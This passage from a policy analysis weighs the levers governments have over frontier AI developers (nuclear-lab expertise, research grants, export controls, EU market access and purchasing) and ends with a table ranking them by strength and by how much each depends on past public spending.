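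The government's classified knowledge of nuclear weapons is harder to replace. Its nuclear security agency helped Anthropic build a system that detects dangerous questions about nuclear weapons. After Trump's February announcement, the agency issued stop-work orders to the company and told its own teams to pause projects that used Anthropic's AI. But threatening to withhold this knowledge is a poor way to enforce safety terms. If a developer refused the terms, the government would have to carry out the threat, which would leave the developer less able to test its model for the danger that worried officials.

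This lever has the closest connection to past public spending, which paid for the laboratories, their data and the nuclear research. But the government could set the same terms for a data centre it had just bought, so its power to set them does not depend on having funded past research.

### Research grants

Grants give governments the least influence over frontier developers, although they are the lever the argument from research funding would suggest first. Federal agencies get their authority from the laws that set up their grant programmes, and most recipients are universities.

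An agency could require every university it funds to test the AI models its researchers train, whoever paid for the project. The NIH already does something similar for genetic engineering. But the rule would most burden researchers whose models pose the least risk.

Agencies could try to influence AI companies through what researchers buy. Following the White House policy on synthetic DNA, they could require grant recipients to use only AI models whose developers publish their safety test results.

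The market is probably too small for this to work. Even if researchers spent a tenth of all federal AI research money on access to models, developers would together receive less than $400 million a year, while Anthropic alone earned $17 billion in three months. DNA suppliers depend much more on research laboratories than AI developers do.

Grants can still help without giving governments leverage over developers. An agency can pay academics to develop better tests for dangerous abilities, and regulators in Washington or Brussels can then require developers to use those tests.

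### Ranking the levers

The table ranks the levers primarily by how much a frontier developer would lose by refusing. Export controls come first because one order took two leading models off the market for nineteen days. The European rules come second but are the best instrument for safety, since developers can read the duties in advance and challenge a penalty in court. Purchasing would rank lower without the supply-chain label, which means that refusing terms on a small contract can put a developer's other business at risk.

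The reliance ranking shows how much each lever depends on past public spending. Public resources rank first because of the national laboratories. Research grants rank second only because the same agencies often still fund the same universities. The other three levers don't depend on past spending at all.

| Strength | Lever | Legal source | What refusal could cost a developer | Safety terms so far | Reliance on past public spending |
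|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Export controls | Export Control Reform Act | Sales of the model, and criminal penalties | Two models withdrawn, with no published test to pass | None |
| 2 | European market access | EU AI Act | Up to 3 percent of turnover, or the European market | Testing, incident reports and security | None |
| 3 | Purchasing and the supply-chain label | Federal contract law and two supply-chain laws | The contract, and perhaps billions in other business | Tests of military versions; also used against a developer's own limits | None |
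| 4 | Land, power, computing and data | Laws on federal property and laboratories | A faster route to power, or expertise that is hard to replace | Model evaluations under Biden's order, later revoked | First: past spending built the laboratories and their data |
| 5 | Research grants | Laws setting up grant programmes | Almost nothing | None that reach frontier models | Second: the funding relationship continues, but only new grants carry terms |
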